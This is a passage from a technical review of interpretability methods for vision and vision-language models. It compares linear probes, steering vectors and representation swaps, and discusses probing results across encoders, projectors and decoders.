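Savietto and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts, meaning that the probes found directions that separate the training images but that the model doesn't use. Their comparison can't fully establish this because they changed both the method and the images. They trained the probes on scenes with several objects but took the averages from images with only one. A cleaner experiment would also train probes on the single-object images and calculate averages from the scenes with several objects.

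Some of their results separate the two explanations. The PCA probes and equal-weight probes used the same kind of crowded scenes as the original probes, but in Qwen2.5-VL they raised success on colour-shape combinations from 0 to between 38 and 54 per cent. The equal-weight probe was only 88.3 per cent accurate in that model, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original. So a probe can find a useful direction using crowded scenes, and a more accurate probe won't necessarily find one. How much of the remaining gap comes from the training images is still unknown.

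The steering formula itself puts probe vectors at a disadvantage. The size of the edit is $h^\top v_A$, the activation's component along the concept vector. Take the example where $x_2$ records a tenth of the noise, so the probe points along $(1, -10)$. Scaled to length 1, it gives

$$h^\top v_A = \frac{(s+d) - 10 \times 0.1d}{\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.1\,s.$$

The edit is only about a tenth as large as the redness in the activations, and it mostly changes the coordinate that contains no redness. A larger edit might work better, but Savietto and colleagues didn't vary its size.

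The change from drawings to photographs may also have contributed, since they measured the colour probes' accuracy only on synthetic images. It can't be the main reason, because the probe vectors for colour-shape combinations failed on synthetic images too.

Studies of language models have found similar gaps between probing and steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later computation. Steering improved substantially, while median probe accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Ordinary probes evidently use some directions that help prediction but have little effect on the model's output.

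Whether steering works also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found some concepts in the activations at layers well before those where steering had any effect. Steering worked only at late layers, where the concept's direction lined up with the words the model might output. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways, including a mean difference, of choosing a direction that predicted correct answers, but none of them consistently improved the answers.

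In some cases, a weak probe is a simpler explanation for why removing a direction has no effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that removing directions found by probes that scored 0.632 and 0.710 did not change a language model's behaviour, but removing one found by a probe that scored 0.778 did. Weak probes can't explain the colour result, though, because the probes there were almost perfect.

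Failed steering therefore shows only that a particular edit, at a particular strength and layer, didn't change the model's answer. Colour can still be decodable when steering fails, and Savietto and colleagues' probes identified it in new synthetic scenes with at least 99.6 per cent accuracy. The models may still use colour too, since steering with the averages succeeded in the same models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which compared the use of directions for probing and steering in three language models, recommends checking how well a probe direction steers before using it to steer.

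### Swapping shape and colour

A swap takes the new value from a real image, so there is no need to choose a steering strength. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) used swaps to study how vision transformers judge whether two objects are the same. The objects had 256 possible combinations of 16 shapes and 16 colours, and two objects counted as the same only if both shape and colour matched. After further training on 6,400 images of object pairs, CLIP reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on new images and DINOv2 99.5 per cent.

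To find the part of the activations that holds colour, they used a method called distributed alignment search. It learns a rotation $R$, which expresses the activations in new coordinates, and a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, which selects some of those coordinates. The swap replaces the selected coordinates of a base image with those of a source image:

$$h' = R^\top\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

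where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The search adjusts $R$ and $m$ until the swap changes the model's answer in the intended way, with a penalty for selecting too many coordinates. Lepori and colleagues repeated it for each layer, separately for shape and colour.

Suppose the base image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, so the right answer is "different". The source image contains a brown object, and its right answer is also "different". If the swap transfers only that object's colour to the orange cross, the model should treat the base image as showing two brown crosses and answer "same". If the swap instead copies the source image's answer, or transfers the shape of an object that isn't a cross along with its colour, the answer should still be "different".

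In the models with small patches, each object covered four patches. During the search, the researchers shuffled the source object's patches before the swap, so the top-left patch might receive its new colour from the bottom-right one. The swap could then succeed only if every patch carried the colour of the whole object.

In the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, swapping either shape or colour worked without disturbing the other property. In CLIP, the swaps did no better than chance from layer 5 of 12 onwards. As a control, Lepori and colleagues copied the property from the wrong object in the source image, which changed the answers no more often than chance.

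In a further experiment, the researchers trained six models on only 32 of the 256 combinations. At each model's best layer, the success rate, averaged over shape and colour, ranged from roughly 30 to 90 per cent. Models with higher success rates also did better on new combinations and on entirely new shapes and colours. Six models is a small sample, but another experiment supports this link. When the researchers trained a transformer from scratch and pushed it to store shape and colour in separate parts of its activations, its accuracy on new images rose from 76.5 to 94.6 per cent. The extra training also gave the model shape and colour labels, which may explain some of the gain.

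All these results come from models trained specifically to compare shapes and colours. They show that these models use separate representations of shape and colour for that task, but not that an ordinary CLIP model uses such representations in the same way to match photographs with captions.

### When a feature remains readable but edits stop working

The same study shows how a feature can remain decodable after the model stops using it. In a harder task, the models had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, for example whether both pairs contained identical objects. Lepori and colleagues trained linear probes to decode each pair's relation from its patches. In CLIP, probe accuracy peaked around layer 5 and stayed at that level through the remaining layers.

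The researchers then added the probe's "different" direction to a pair of identical objects, or its "same" direction to a pair of different ones. At layer 5, this reliably changed the model's final answer as intended. At later layers, the intervention soon stopped working, although the probes were just as accurate. As a control, the researchers added the "same" direction to a pair that was already the same, which had little effect.

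By those later layers, the model had probably already used the judgement or copied it elsewhere. Attention from the objects to background patches increased strongly after layer 6, which is consistent with copying. A researcher who probed only layer 10 would easily find the judgement and might wrongly conclude that the model still relies on it there. One could similarly overestimate the role of shape in the networks that mostly classified by texture.

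In the experiment, the probe direction at layer 5 steered well without any rescaling, so the poor results for colour don't mean that probe directions steer poorly in general.

### Objections to interventions and the replies

An edit may produce activations that no image would produce, and the model's response to them may have little to do with how it normally works. Lepori and colleagues' results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. They replaced the colour or shape representations of both objects with new vectors and checked whether the model could still tell if the vectors matched. It did best with sums of two real representations, less well with their averages, and failed with random vectors.

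One precaution is to compare the edit with a random edit of the same size. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered the events in generated stories, a random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.58 percentage points at one strength. Compared with that random direction, the probe's direction raised the share by 23.70 points and its reverse lowered it by 17.78. The probe's direction clearly had its own effect, but comparing it only with the unsteered model would have given the wrong size for that effect. The third object in Savietto and colleagues' test serves a similar purpose, since an edit that damages the whole picture should also make the model miss that object.

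For colour, an even better check is to recolour a photograph of a red mug blue, run it through the model, and compare its activations with those from the original photograph after steering them towards blue. If they are similar, steering has produced a state that occurs naturally. This is much harder for object category, because turning a dog into a cat also changes the outline, texture and pose, and there is no single correct picture to compare with.

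A subtler objection is that a search for a successful swap may find directions that work for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues raised it in 2023 against distributed alignment search. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 for red objects and 0 for all others, but later layers ignore it. Suppose also that $x_2$ is 0 for every real image, but the model would answer "red" if it ever rose above 0.3. Swapping either number alone between a red object and a grey one changes nothing. Now swap along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The red object's activations are $(1, 0)$ and the grey one's are $(0, 0)$, so the grey object becomes

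$$h' = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\right) v = (0.5,\; 0.5).$$

Since $x_2$ is now 0.5, the model answers "red". The search would accept this direction as the model's representation of red, although the model never uses $x_1$, and although $x_2$ never varies in practice.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of such an illusion also covers reasonable explanations, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how they trained and tested their swaps. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and followed the recommended practice of editing the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, instead of the activations inside an MLP, which may contain more directions that the rest of the model ignores.

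Their wrong-object control doesn't rule out an illusion, because the false swap in the example would also pass it. Taking the value from a grey object would leave $x_2$ at 0. Checking the range of the activations would detect the false swap, since no real image gives $x_2$ a value of 0.5. The link between successful swaps and accuracy on new shapes and colours is also some evidence against an illusion, because we wouldn't expect swaps along a direction that the model never normally uses to predict how well it generalises.

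## From image encoder to answer: probes along a vision-language model

Suppose a vision-language model is given a photograph of a beagle and answers "bloodhound". The vision encoder may have given the two breeds nearly identical vectors, the projector may have lost the difference, or the language decoder may have received distinguishable vectors but failed to produce the right word. To tell these cases apart, researchers train the same kind of probe on the output of each part and compare its accuracy with that of the model's written answers.

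### One probe at three stages

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues did this for four models with a language decoder, including LLaVA-1.5. They trained one linear probe on the average of the image vectors leaving the encoder and another on the average of those leaving the projector. For the third probe, they asked the model a question with a list of possible answers and averaged the decoder's vectors over the tokens of its response. They also checked the written response against the list.

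Each recognition test had 15 classes. The counting and spatial tests used synthetic scenes. Counting scenes contained one to four objects, and spatial scenes contained two, with one left of, right of, above or below the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Task | Chance | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Response probe | Written answer |
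|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects in photographs | 6.7 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 6.7 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 6.7 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Spatial relation | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

For common objects, the encoder and projector probes scored above 95 per cent in all four models. The similarity between these two stages is partly a matter of algebra. In the original LLaVA, the projector is a single matrix $W$. If $\bar z$ is the average of the encoder's vectors $z_i$, a probe with weights $u$ on the projector's output computes

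$$u^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W z_i\Big) = (W^\top u)^\top \bar z,$$

which a probe on the encoder could have computed too. A linear projector can therefore never make a property more decodable for this kind of probe. It makes one less decodable only if it maps different vectors to the same place or squeezes them so close together that a probe can't learn to separate them. LLaVA-1.5's projector includes a nonlinear step, so its scores may move in either direction, but large changes would be surprising.

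Accuracy drops most after the projector, and the drop is much bigger for breeds and species than for common objects. In the four models, projector probes identified 87 to 93 per cent of dog breeds, while only 12 to 31 per cent of the written answers were right. LLaVA-1.5 scored 19.9 per cent, not far above the 11.6 per cent that Vicuna, the text-only language model from which its decoder started, scored on the same questions without the picture. For common objects, LLaVA-1.5 scored 90.2 per cent and Vicuna 8.7.

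Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Only about 1,100 (0.17 per cent) of the 665,000 examples used to tune LLaVA's projector and decoder concern dog breeds. The researchers cite earlier work showing that text-only language models have a good deal of knowledge about such breeds, so the decoder may have the knowledge but too little training in connecting it to image vectors. In LLaVA-NEXT, a later version, breed accuracy rose from 31.0 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter decoder to 36.9 per cent with 13 billion parameters and 49.4 per cent with 34 billion. Nobody tested the training-data explanation directly by retraining a model with more pictures of dogs.

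The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from 1,500 labelled photographs, about a hundred per breed, whereas the model received only a list of names. Those labels therefore account for part of the gap between 91.9 and 19.9 per cent.

### Does averaging over the response cause the drop?

Averaging over tokens can weaken a signal, as averaging over patches does, but this is unlikely to explain LLaVA-1.5's result. The researchers told the model to answer in one word, so there was little to average over. Probing with the same averaging still gave 91.1 per cent accuracy on common objects. The model's written answers, which involve no averaging, were as poor as the response probe on bird species and worse on dogs.

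The choice of positions matters more than the averaging. The decoder uses the vectors at the response positions to write its next token, so they may contain little besides the answer it has settled on. Suppose they contained nothing else. Let $P(a,b)$ be the share of photographs for which the model writes breed $a$ and the true breed is $b$. The best possible probe would then score

$$\sum_a \max_b P(a,b) \;\ge\; \sum_a P(a,a),$$

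where the right-hand side is the accuracy of the written answers. The probe can beat the answers only by learning the model's habits, for example that it usually writes "Japanese spaniel" for a papillon. In the table, the response probe is within about two points of the written answer on every task except dog breeds, where it is six points better. For LLaVA-1.5, then, the third probe is close to a second measurement of the answer. It gives little information about what the decoder holds elsewhere.

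The decoder also has a vector at each image position in every layer, which Chandhok and colleagues did not probe. The breed could remain perfectly decodable from these vectors without being transferred to the response positions. Their results establish that a linear probe can recover the breed from the decoder's input and that the breed is mostly absent from the answer, but not that the decoder destroys this information.

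The response vectors can hold more than the answer, as in InstructBLIP, another of the four models. On bird species, its response probe scored 60.7 per cent, while its written answers scored 13.0 per cent. The model may have represented the right species without naming it, or it may have consistently used the wrong names.

### Why spatial relations seem to go the other way

For spatial relations, the pattern reverses only in LLaVA-1.5, where scores are lowest at the encoder. The contrast is sharper in the 13-billion-parameter version, which scored 50.5 per cent at the encoder and 74.0 per cent in its written answers. LLaVA-NEXT fell from 49.8 to 37.6 per cent, and the answers of the other two models were close to chance.

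Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses spatial information and that LLaVA-1.5's decoder makes up for some of the loss. Their design suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the encoder probe never receives the question. For a picture of a dog to the left of a cat, the right answer to "What is the spatial location of dog relative to cat?" is "left", but it becomes "right" if the question names the cat first. If the order of the two objects in the question is random, even a perfect probe can determine only whether they are side by side or one above the other. It must then guess between the two remaining labels, which limits its accuracy to 50 per cent.

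The encoder probes scored between 47.0 and 50.5 per cent in all the models tested, including three without a language decoder, as one would expect from probes that have reached this limit. Among the projectors, only InstructBLIP's scored clearly above the limit, at 57.0 per cent, and it receives the question along with the image.

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy is another reason to doubt that the encoder lacks the information. The decoder receives information about a picture only through the encoder's vectors, and text-only Vicuna scored 25.6 per cent on these questions, which is chance. If LLaVA-1.5 answers 74 per cent correctly, the vectors must contain enough information to support that accuracy. A fair probe would need an input specifying which object the question is about, and separate vectors for the two objects, because averaging discards much of the layout.

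### The same encoder before and after vision-language training

LLaVA's developers kept the encoder fixed, but other developers continue training theirs together with the decoder. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* tests how this affects colour and object information. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva compared the encoders of three vision-language models, Molmo, mPLUG-Owl and PaliGemma, with the encoders they were trained from, which were CLIP for the first two and SigLIP for PaliGemma.

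They used their greyscale photographs of 708 kinds of object and the same two linear probes as before, one for canonical colour and one for the object's identity. They then probed every decoder layer, averaging the vectors at the image positions, which makes the result much more comparable to the encoder's than averaging over response tokens would. The table gives the best layer's accuracy in per cent, along with the models' written answers to questions about the same photographs.

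| Model | Property | Original encoder | Encoder after training | Decoder, image positions | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | Canonical colour | 43.9 | 36.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Molmo | Object | 65.0 | 26.2 | 59.7 | 53.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Canonical colour | 43.0 | 30.8 | 40.6 | 25.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Object | 64.4 | 7.0 | 57.5 | 57.1 |
| PaliGemma | Canonical colour | 43.3 | 42.9 | 43.2 | 4.1 |
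| PaliGemma | Object | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 61.3 |

In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, training made colour and especially object identity harder to decode from the encoder. Both became decodable again later in the model. In Molmo, colour was back near its original level at the first decoder layer, while object identity recovered more gradually. PaliGemma showed no such loss because its encoder hardly changed.

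Chen and colleagues also found where the recovery happens in mPLUG-Owl. This model's projector, which its developers call a visual abstractor, uses attention to gather information from all the patches into a small set of new vectors. Object recognition was already much higher at the abstractor's output, and the first decoder layer changed it only slightly. They ran this test only for objects, so it isn't known whether colour returns at the same point.

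In the mPLUG-Owl encoder, a linear probe could identify no more than 7.0 per cent of the objects at any layer, yet the colour probe reached 30.8 per cent accuracy on canonical colour, more than twice the majority baseline. The colour probe therefore can't have depended much on linearly decodable object identity. It more likely used coarser properties, such as the object's broad group or the remaining brightness cues.

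### Reformatting or loss

Chen and colleagues infer that training reformatted the information in these two encoders rather than removed it. They rely on the data-processing inequality, which applies because the decoder receives the photograph only through the encoder. If a probe on mPLUG-Owl's decoder identifies 57.5 per cent of the objects, the encoder's output must have contained enough information to identify at least that many, even though a linear probe on the average vector identified only 7.0 per cent.

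A small example shows how this can happen. Let an image have two patches with vectors

$$z_1 = m + c, \qquad z_2 = m - c,$$

where $c$ depends on the object and $m$ doesn't. The average is $m$, so a probe on the average learns nothing about the object. An attention step that gives the patches weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produces $m + 0.8c$, from which a linear probe can read the object easily. mPLUG-Owl's abstractor is able to make this kind of unequal mixture. Information could also survive in a nonlinear form within each patch, and a nonlinear probe on the encoder would help to separate the two possibilities.

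Some of the fall may come from the L2 penalty on the probes' weights. If training had shrunk an encoder's activations to a tenth of their size, a probe would need weights ten times as large to give the same predictions, and the penalty would be a hundred times greater. Rescaling every encoder's activations to the same spread before fitting the probes would remove this concern.

The argument for reformatting is also weaker for colour than for objects. A language decoder learns from text that lemons are yellow. If it can identify a lemon from the image vectors, it may supply the colour from that training, and the encoder's output would then need to contain the object but not represent yellow things as alike. Colour scores in the decoder never exceeded those in the original encoder, so there is no sign that the decoder added much. But the scores can't exclude it, because a return to the original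 encoder's level could combine some surviving colour information with some knowledge from text.

The researchers also ran the decoder on blank images, and the probes then scored close to the majority baseline. This rules out the possibility that their accuracy comes from something other than the photograph, such as the wording of the prompt or leaked labels. The test shows little else, because the same blank image and prompt always produce the same activation vector, and a probe then has to give the same answer every time. Removing the photograph also removes the effects of backgrounds, drawing styles and the decoder's own knowledge, so the baseline can't show how much any of them contributes.

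The written answers are even harder to interpret. PaliGemma named the typical colour correctly 4.1 per cent of the time, while a probe on its decoder reached 43.2 per cent. A model that replied "grey" to every question would score 6.8 per cent, because 48 of the 708 classes are grey. A result below that suggests that PaliGemma misread the question or answered in an unexpected form, not that it lacked colour information. The object scores are also hard to compare, because the researchers accepted several names for each object in the written answers, while the probe had to pick the exact class out of 708.

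### Reading coordinates from a chart

Some tests probe for information that has a precise value, which allows better control over what the probe can memorise. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) generated scatter plots with up to 16 points on an eight-by-eight grid. Each point had its own combination of shape and colour, so they could ask a model for the coordinates of the red square, for example. Averaged over plots of different sizes, LLaVA-OneVision gave the right coordinates 41.9 per cent of the time, LLaMA-3.2 63.9 per cent and InternVL3 91.5 per cent.

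For each of the 16 possible points, they trained a linear probe to predict its horizontal and vertical coordinates. The training plots included every horizontal and vertical value but only 48 of the 64 combinations, and the other 16 were used for testing. A probe that had only learned to recognise individual grid cells would fail this test. The probe had plenty of capacity to learn the cells individually, since in LLaMA-3.2's encoder it received about two million numbers per image and had only 1,200 training images. To succeed, it needed activations that represent a point's column in the same way whichever row the point is in.

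The probes reached 100 per cent accuracy in the encoders of all three models. Accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision's language decoder and did not recover. In LLaMA-3.2's decoder, it rose through the layers, with a jump after the first layer that receives image information, but never reached the encoder's level. In InternVL3's decoder, it stayed fairly high throughout. Ranking the models by probe accuracy in the decoder gives roughly the same order as ranking them by the accuracy of their answers, but three models are too few to establish a link.

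Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the handover from vision to language. The probe scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the two sets of probes read different positions. The encoder probes received every image patch separately, while the decoder probes received only the words of the prompt. In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, the image vectors also pass through the decoder, and the coordinates may have been decodable there. The drop in scores shows that the coordinates did not reach the text positions in a linear form.

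Two further experiments support the handover explanation without using probes. When the researchers supplied the correct coordinates as text, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did much better on most of the other chart questions, so the later reasoning was not the main obstacle. The models also improved after fine-tuning on 100,000 chart questions, with LLaVA-OneVision giving the right coordinates 88.0 per cent of the time. But fine-tuning changed every part of the model, so the improvement doesn't show which part had caused the errors.

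### When the question changes the image vectors

Comparisons along the decoder rest on the assumption that an object's vectors depend on the image, but the vectors may also depend on the question. In a decoder that reads its input from left to right, each vector can draw only on what comes before it, so the question can affect the image vectors only if it comes before the image.

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* tested this by placing the question before the image. Each image contained three coloured shapes, and the question referred to one or more of them, for example by asking what is above the green square. The researchers trained probes on the image vectors of single shapes to predict whether the question referred to that shape. Accuracy was near chance (50 per cent) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers.

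The controls kept the pictures and labels and changed only the text. One had no text, one had a caption listing the shapes in the picture, and one had a caption listing shapes that weren't there. Probes trained separately for each control stayed at chance in every layer. Unlike a control with shuffled labels, the empty prompt shows that nothing in the pictures gave the labels away, such as a tendency for the right shape to be on the left, and the accurate caption shows that mentioning a shape isn't enough for a probe to predict the label.

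The prompt also changed how strongly the vectors expressed colour and shape. The researchers measured how far each object's vectors pointed along the concept vectors for its own colour and shape. Compared with a plain caption, an instruction to focus on colour raised the colour measurement more than the shape measurement, and an instruction to focus on shape did the reverse. When a question singled out the front shape in an overlapping pair, the measurements for that shape's attributes rose, while those for colours and shapes absent from the picture stayed near zero.

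A colour probe's accuracy at a decoder layer can depend on the prompt. A researcher comparing two models should give both the same prompt, in the same place relative to the image. Repeating the test with an empty prompt and an unrelated one would show how much of the accuracy depends on the question.

### What vision training adds to the decoder

The decoder was trained on text before it received any images, so a probe may find visual structure that didn't come from vision training. Comparing the decoder with an untrained one can't separate the effects of text training from those of vision training. That requires comparing it with the same language model before vision training.

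Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, made such a comparison for Qwen 2.5 and for Pixtral, whose text-only counterpart is Mistral Nemo. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order. A model had to count each kind of shape, either from the drawn image or from the program's text. The vision-trained models did well with the image but far worse with the text, where they did about as badly as their text-only counterparts.

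In the probe tests too, the vision-trained decoders generally did no better than the text-only ones. One set of linear probes predicted the number of rectangles or trapeziums from the average vector at each decoder layer. Another set learned to match the vector for a program to DINOv2's vector for the picture the program draws. Both sets did better on the trained decoders than on a decoder with random weights, so the trained decoders had learned something relevant.

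A researcher who used only the random decoder for comparison might have credited vision training with structure that came from text. The same mistake is possible with canonical colour. If a probe finds "yellow" in a vision-language model's vector for the word "banana", the result should be compared with the text-only version of the model, especially since a language model trained without images scored about as well as SigLIP on object attributes in Oneata and colleagues' experiments.

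To check that the decoder was capable of more, Singh and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen 2.5's vision-trained decoder to reproduce, from the program alone, the activations that the original produced from the image. The copy got better at counting shapes from text, even though this training included no counting task. All these counting results come from one synthetic task. They are also for text input, so they don't imply that vision training leaves the decoder's handling of images unchanged.

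### What follows from a gap between probe and answer

On dog breeds, a linear probe trained on labelled examples from LLaVA-1.5's image encoder was right for 91.9 per cent of the photographs, while the model's written answers were right for 19.9 per cent. The probe was therefore right where the model was wrong for at least 72 per cent of the photographs. In those cases, the encoder's vectors distinguished the breed well enough for the probe to identify it, but the model's answer did not reflect this.

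The probe result alone doesn't show what went wrong afterwards. The decoder may be unable to read the directions the probe uses, as happened when near-perfect colour probes made poor steering vectors. It may read them but connect them to the wrong name, or it may misinterpret the question. Probing the image positions at each decoder layer would show whether the breed stays decodable. Steering those vectors from one breed's average to another's would show whether the decoder responds to the difference. Putting a few labelled photographs in the prompt would help test for a naming problem, since it would give the model some of the probe's advantage.

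When the model's answers are more accurate than the probe's, as with spatial relations in LLaVA-1.5, the gap is evidence against the probe, because the information must have been available to the model if a text-only model can't answer the question without the picture. When the two are equally accurate, the model may still have reached its answer in another way, for example by recognising a banana and inferring that it is yellow instead of using its visible colour.

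These tests require access to a model's activations, so people outside the company that built it can run them only if its weights are public. Chandhok and colleagues left out GPT-4V and Gemini for this reason. Tartaglini and colleagues could score the answers of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave the right coordinates at least 99.6 per cent of the time, but could not look for the coordinates in the models' activations. Before-and-after comparisons also require the original encoder or the text-only decoder to be public. Singh and colleagues found three families of models that met this condition, and had to drop LLaVA because it counted the shapes correctly in only 6 per cent of the images.

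## How the feature level changes comparisons between layers and models

The probe for canonical colour on CLIP had ten possible labels and was 41.5 per cent accurate, against a majority baseline of 13.98 per cent. Li and colleagues' probe for grouping on DINOv2 had two possible labels and was 90.2 per cent accurate, against a majority baseline of 72.6 per cent. Because the number of labels and the baselines differ, these accuracies don't show that grouping is easier to decode than colour.

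### Correcting for the baseline

One correction divides the probe's gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible. If $a$ is the probe's accuracy and $b$ the baseline, the corrected score is

$$s = \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

It is 0 at the baseline and 1 for a perfect probe, and it equals the net share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes. For colour and grouping, it gives

$$\frac{0.415-0.1398}{1-0.1398} = 0.32, \qquad \frac{0.902-0.726}{1-0.726} = 0.64.$$

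Grouping still comes first. Colour would lead by 27.5 to 17.6 if the ranking used raw points above the baseline, because the colour probe had far more room to improve.

The corrected score depends on the choice of baseline. The grouping score falls to 0.57 if the baseline is Li and colleagues' threshold on the distance between patch vectors, which reached 77.16 per cent. The colour score would be slightly negative if the baseline were guessing an object's colour from its broad group and those guesses were right 45 per cent of the time, as in the invented example of flowers and appliances.

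Three differences remain after the correction. First, the formula assumes that 100 per cent accuracy is possible, but some labels are wrong or debatable. If one colour label in ten were wrong in a way that no probe could predict, the highest possible score would be 0.88. Second, the probes learn from different amounts of data. The colour probe had at most about 2,800 training photographs, while the grouping probe gets 2,016 pairs from the 64 patches of a single photograph. Those pairs are far from independent, however. Third, the colour task is harder by design, because its test objects are of kinds that did not appear in training and their colour is no longer visible.

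A researcher can partly allow for noise and difficulty by replacing the 1 in the denominator with a measured ceiling, such as human accuracy or the accuracy of a large network trained directly on the task. If that ceiling were 60 per cent for canonical colour, CLIP's score would rise from 0.32 to 0.60.

Most of these problems disappear when a researcher uses one task to compare several layers, because the labels, baseline and difficulty stay the same. The resulting curve of accuracy against depth is called a layer profile. Profiles for colour and for objects can have different shapes even if their heights aren't comparable.

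### Do early layers hold colour and late layers objects?

In many accounts of vision models, early layers hold low-level features and late layers hold objects. An influential source is *Network Dissection* (2017), in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues examined single units of convolutional networks. Each unit produces a map of its activity at every position in an image. For each unit, they marked the 0.5 per cent of positions across a whole image collection where it was most active, and compared these regions with regions that people or software had labelled. They counted the unit as a detector for a label if the overlap between the two sets of regions, divided by their union, exceeded 0.04.

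In AlexNet, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two of the five convolutional layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. The pattern held whether the network had learned to classify objects or scenes.

A layer can have few units that match a concept, such as a colour, and still encode it linearly. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of the fifth layer, the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent, but rotation doesn't affect a linear probe's accuracy. Hermann and Lampinen's probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer even before the network was trained.

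The scoring rule also makes it hard to compare the number of colour detectors with the number of object detectors. A unit marks about 0.5 per cent of all positions, so its score for a colour that covers a share $p$ of the pixels is at most $0.005/p$. No unit can therefore pass the threshold for a colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, however closely it matches that colour. All the pixels are divided among eleven colour names, so a few common colours, such as black, probably exceed this limit, while most kinds of object cover far less.

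How a network is trained also affects which features it detects. A network trained to colour greyscale pictures developed almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. Several networks trained without labels had many texture detectors in their last convolutional layer but few object detectors.

Vision transformers show a similar progression. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) annotated about 6,600 features from three models, using sparse autoencoders to find them. These networks re-express activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. Features for colours and lines appeared mainly in early layers, and features for objects became more common later.

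*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) measured both levels in the SigLIP 2 encoder. From the first layer to the last, a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet categories rose from 12.8 to 86.3 per cent, while the quality of images reconstructed from the activations fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the decibel figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.03 and 0.09. The later layers had therefore lost fine detail. However, a blurred photograph also has large pixel errors and keeps its average colour, so the result is little evidence of how well a probe for "red" would work in those layers.

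Decoding accuracy doesn't change with depth in the same way for all low-level features. Texture, for example, can become easier to decode in deeper layers. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) trained linear probes to classify textures by name from an early, a middle and a deep layer of each model. Accuracy was highest in the deep layer for every model except iGPT, a transformer trained to predict an image's next pixel, where it peaked in the middle layer. A name such as "chequered" covers patterns of many colours, sizes and directions, so recognising it takes more computation than averaging pixels.

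### What neighbouring images have in common

Another way to study a layer is to check which images produce the most similar activations in it. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, did this for iGPT, DINOv2 and two ImageNet classifiers, the transformer ViT and the convolutional network ConvNeXt.

The researchers measured edge density, colour warmth (red compared with blue) and texture roughness in 2,000 photographs. For each property, they took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images, which made nine groups. They then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it. Randomly chosen neighbours would share a group 15.2 per cent of the time.

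In the early layers of all four models, the figure was above 48 per cent. It fell clearly towards the end of ViT and ConvNeXt, but DINOv2 and iGPT stayed sensitive to these properties until their late layers. In iGPT it rose to 51 per cent in the middle layers before declining slightly.

Mahaut and Baroni tested for object-level information using photographs that several people had named, measuring how much the names of neighbouring images overlapped. The overlap increased with depth in every model except iGPT, where it stayed low and peaked in the middle layers. The common statement fits the two classifiers best, because DINOv2 gained object information without losing much sensitivity to low-level properties, and iGPT's layers never became strongly organised by object.

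Mahaut and Baroni attribute the difference to training, since a classifier does not need colour once it has identified the category. That is plausible, but DINOv2 and iGPT also have over 1.1 billion parameters each, more than three times as many as the two classifiers, so a fair test would compare models of equal size.

They also trained linear probes for single ImageNet classes at every layer. ConvNeXt's profiles were erratic. For one class, accuracy reached 100 per cent early on, fell to 50 per cent for a few layers and kept jumping back up. They conclude that different layers specialise in different classes. Small test sets probably exaggerated the jumps, because the probes were tested on a tenth of a collection with only 50 photographs per class. Noise can't be the only cause, since ViT and iGPT had smoother profiles in the same test. But ConvNeXt's profile also became much smoother when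 the probes had to distinguish all of a dataset's classes at once.

### Why neighbours and probes can disagree

Mahaut and Baroni write that classifiers *discard* low-level information in their final layers. Nearest neighbours can't establish this, any more than they could show that encoders were "shape-blind", because the features that vary most dominate the distances. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the activation vector $h$ is a sum of independent parts, one for each feature, and part $j$ has variance $v_j$. The average squared distance between two random images is then

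$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-h'\rVert^2 = 2\sum_j v_j.$$

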